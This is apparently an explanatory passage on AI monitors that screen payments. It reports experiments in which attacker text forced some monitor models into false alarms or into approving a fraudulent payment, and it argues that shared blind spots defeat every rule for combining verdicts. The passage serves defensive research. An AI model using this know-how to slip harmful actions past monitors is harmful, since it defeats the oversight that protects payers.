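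In Zanolini's tests, some monitor models were easier to force into false alarms than others. The small models and DeepSeek-V3.2 often blocked correct payments because of attacker text they should have ignored. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all but one case. Making monitors harder to manipulate therefore reduces the risk of forced alarms, which a combination rule can lower only by missing more attacks.

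Some attacks defeat every rule for combining verdicts. In Zanolini's main experiment, one attack left only monitors from a single source approving a correct payment. Another attack could make the same monitors approve a fraudulent payment. The verdicts would be identical, so no rule based on them could handle both cases correctly. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's details with the records solved the problem for the attacks tested, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

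No rule for combining monitors can catch a harmful request that every monitor scores as harmless, so for such requests, shared blind spots matter more than the choice between summing scores and acting on any single alarm. Karne summarizes research on adaptive attacks that found layered AI safeguards can fail together.
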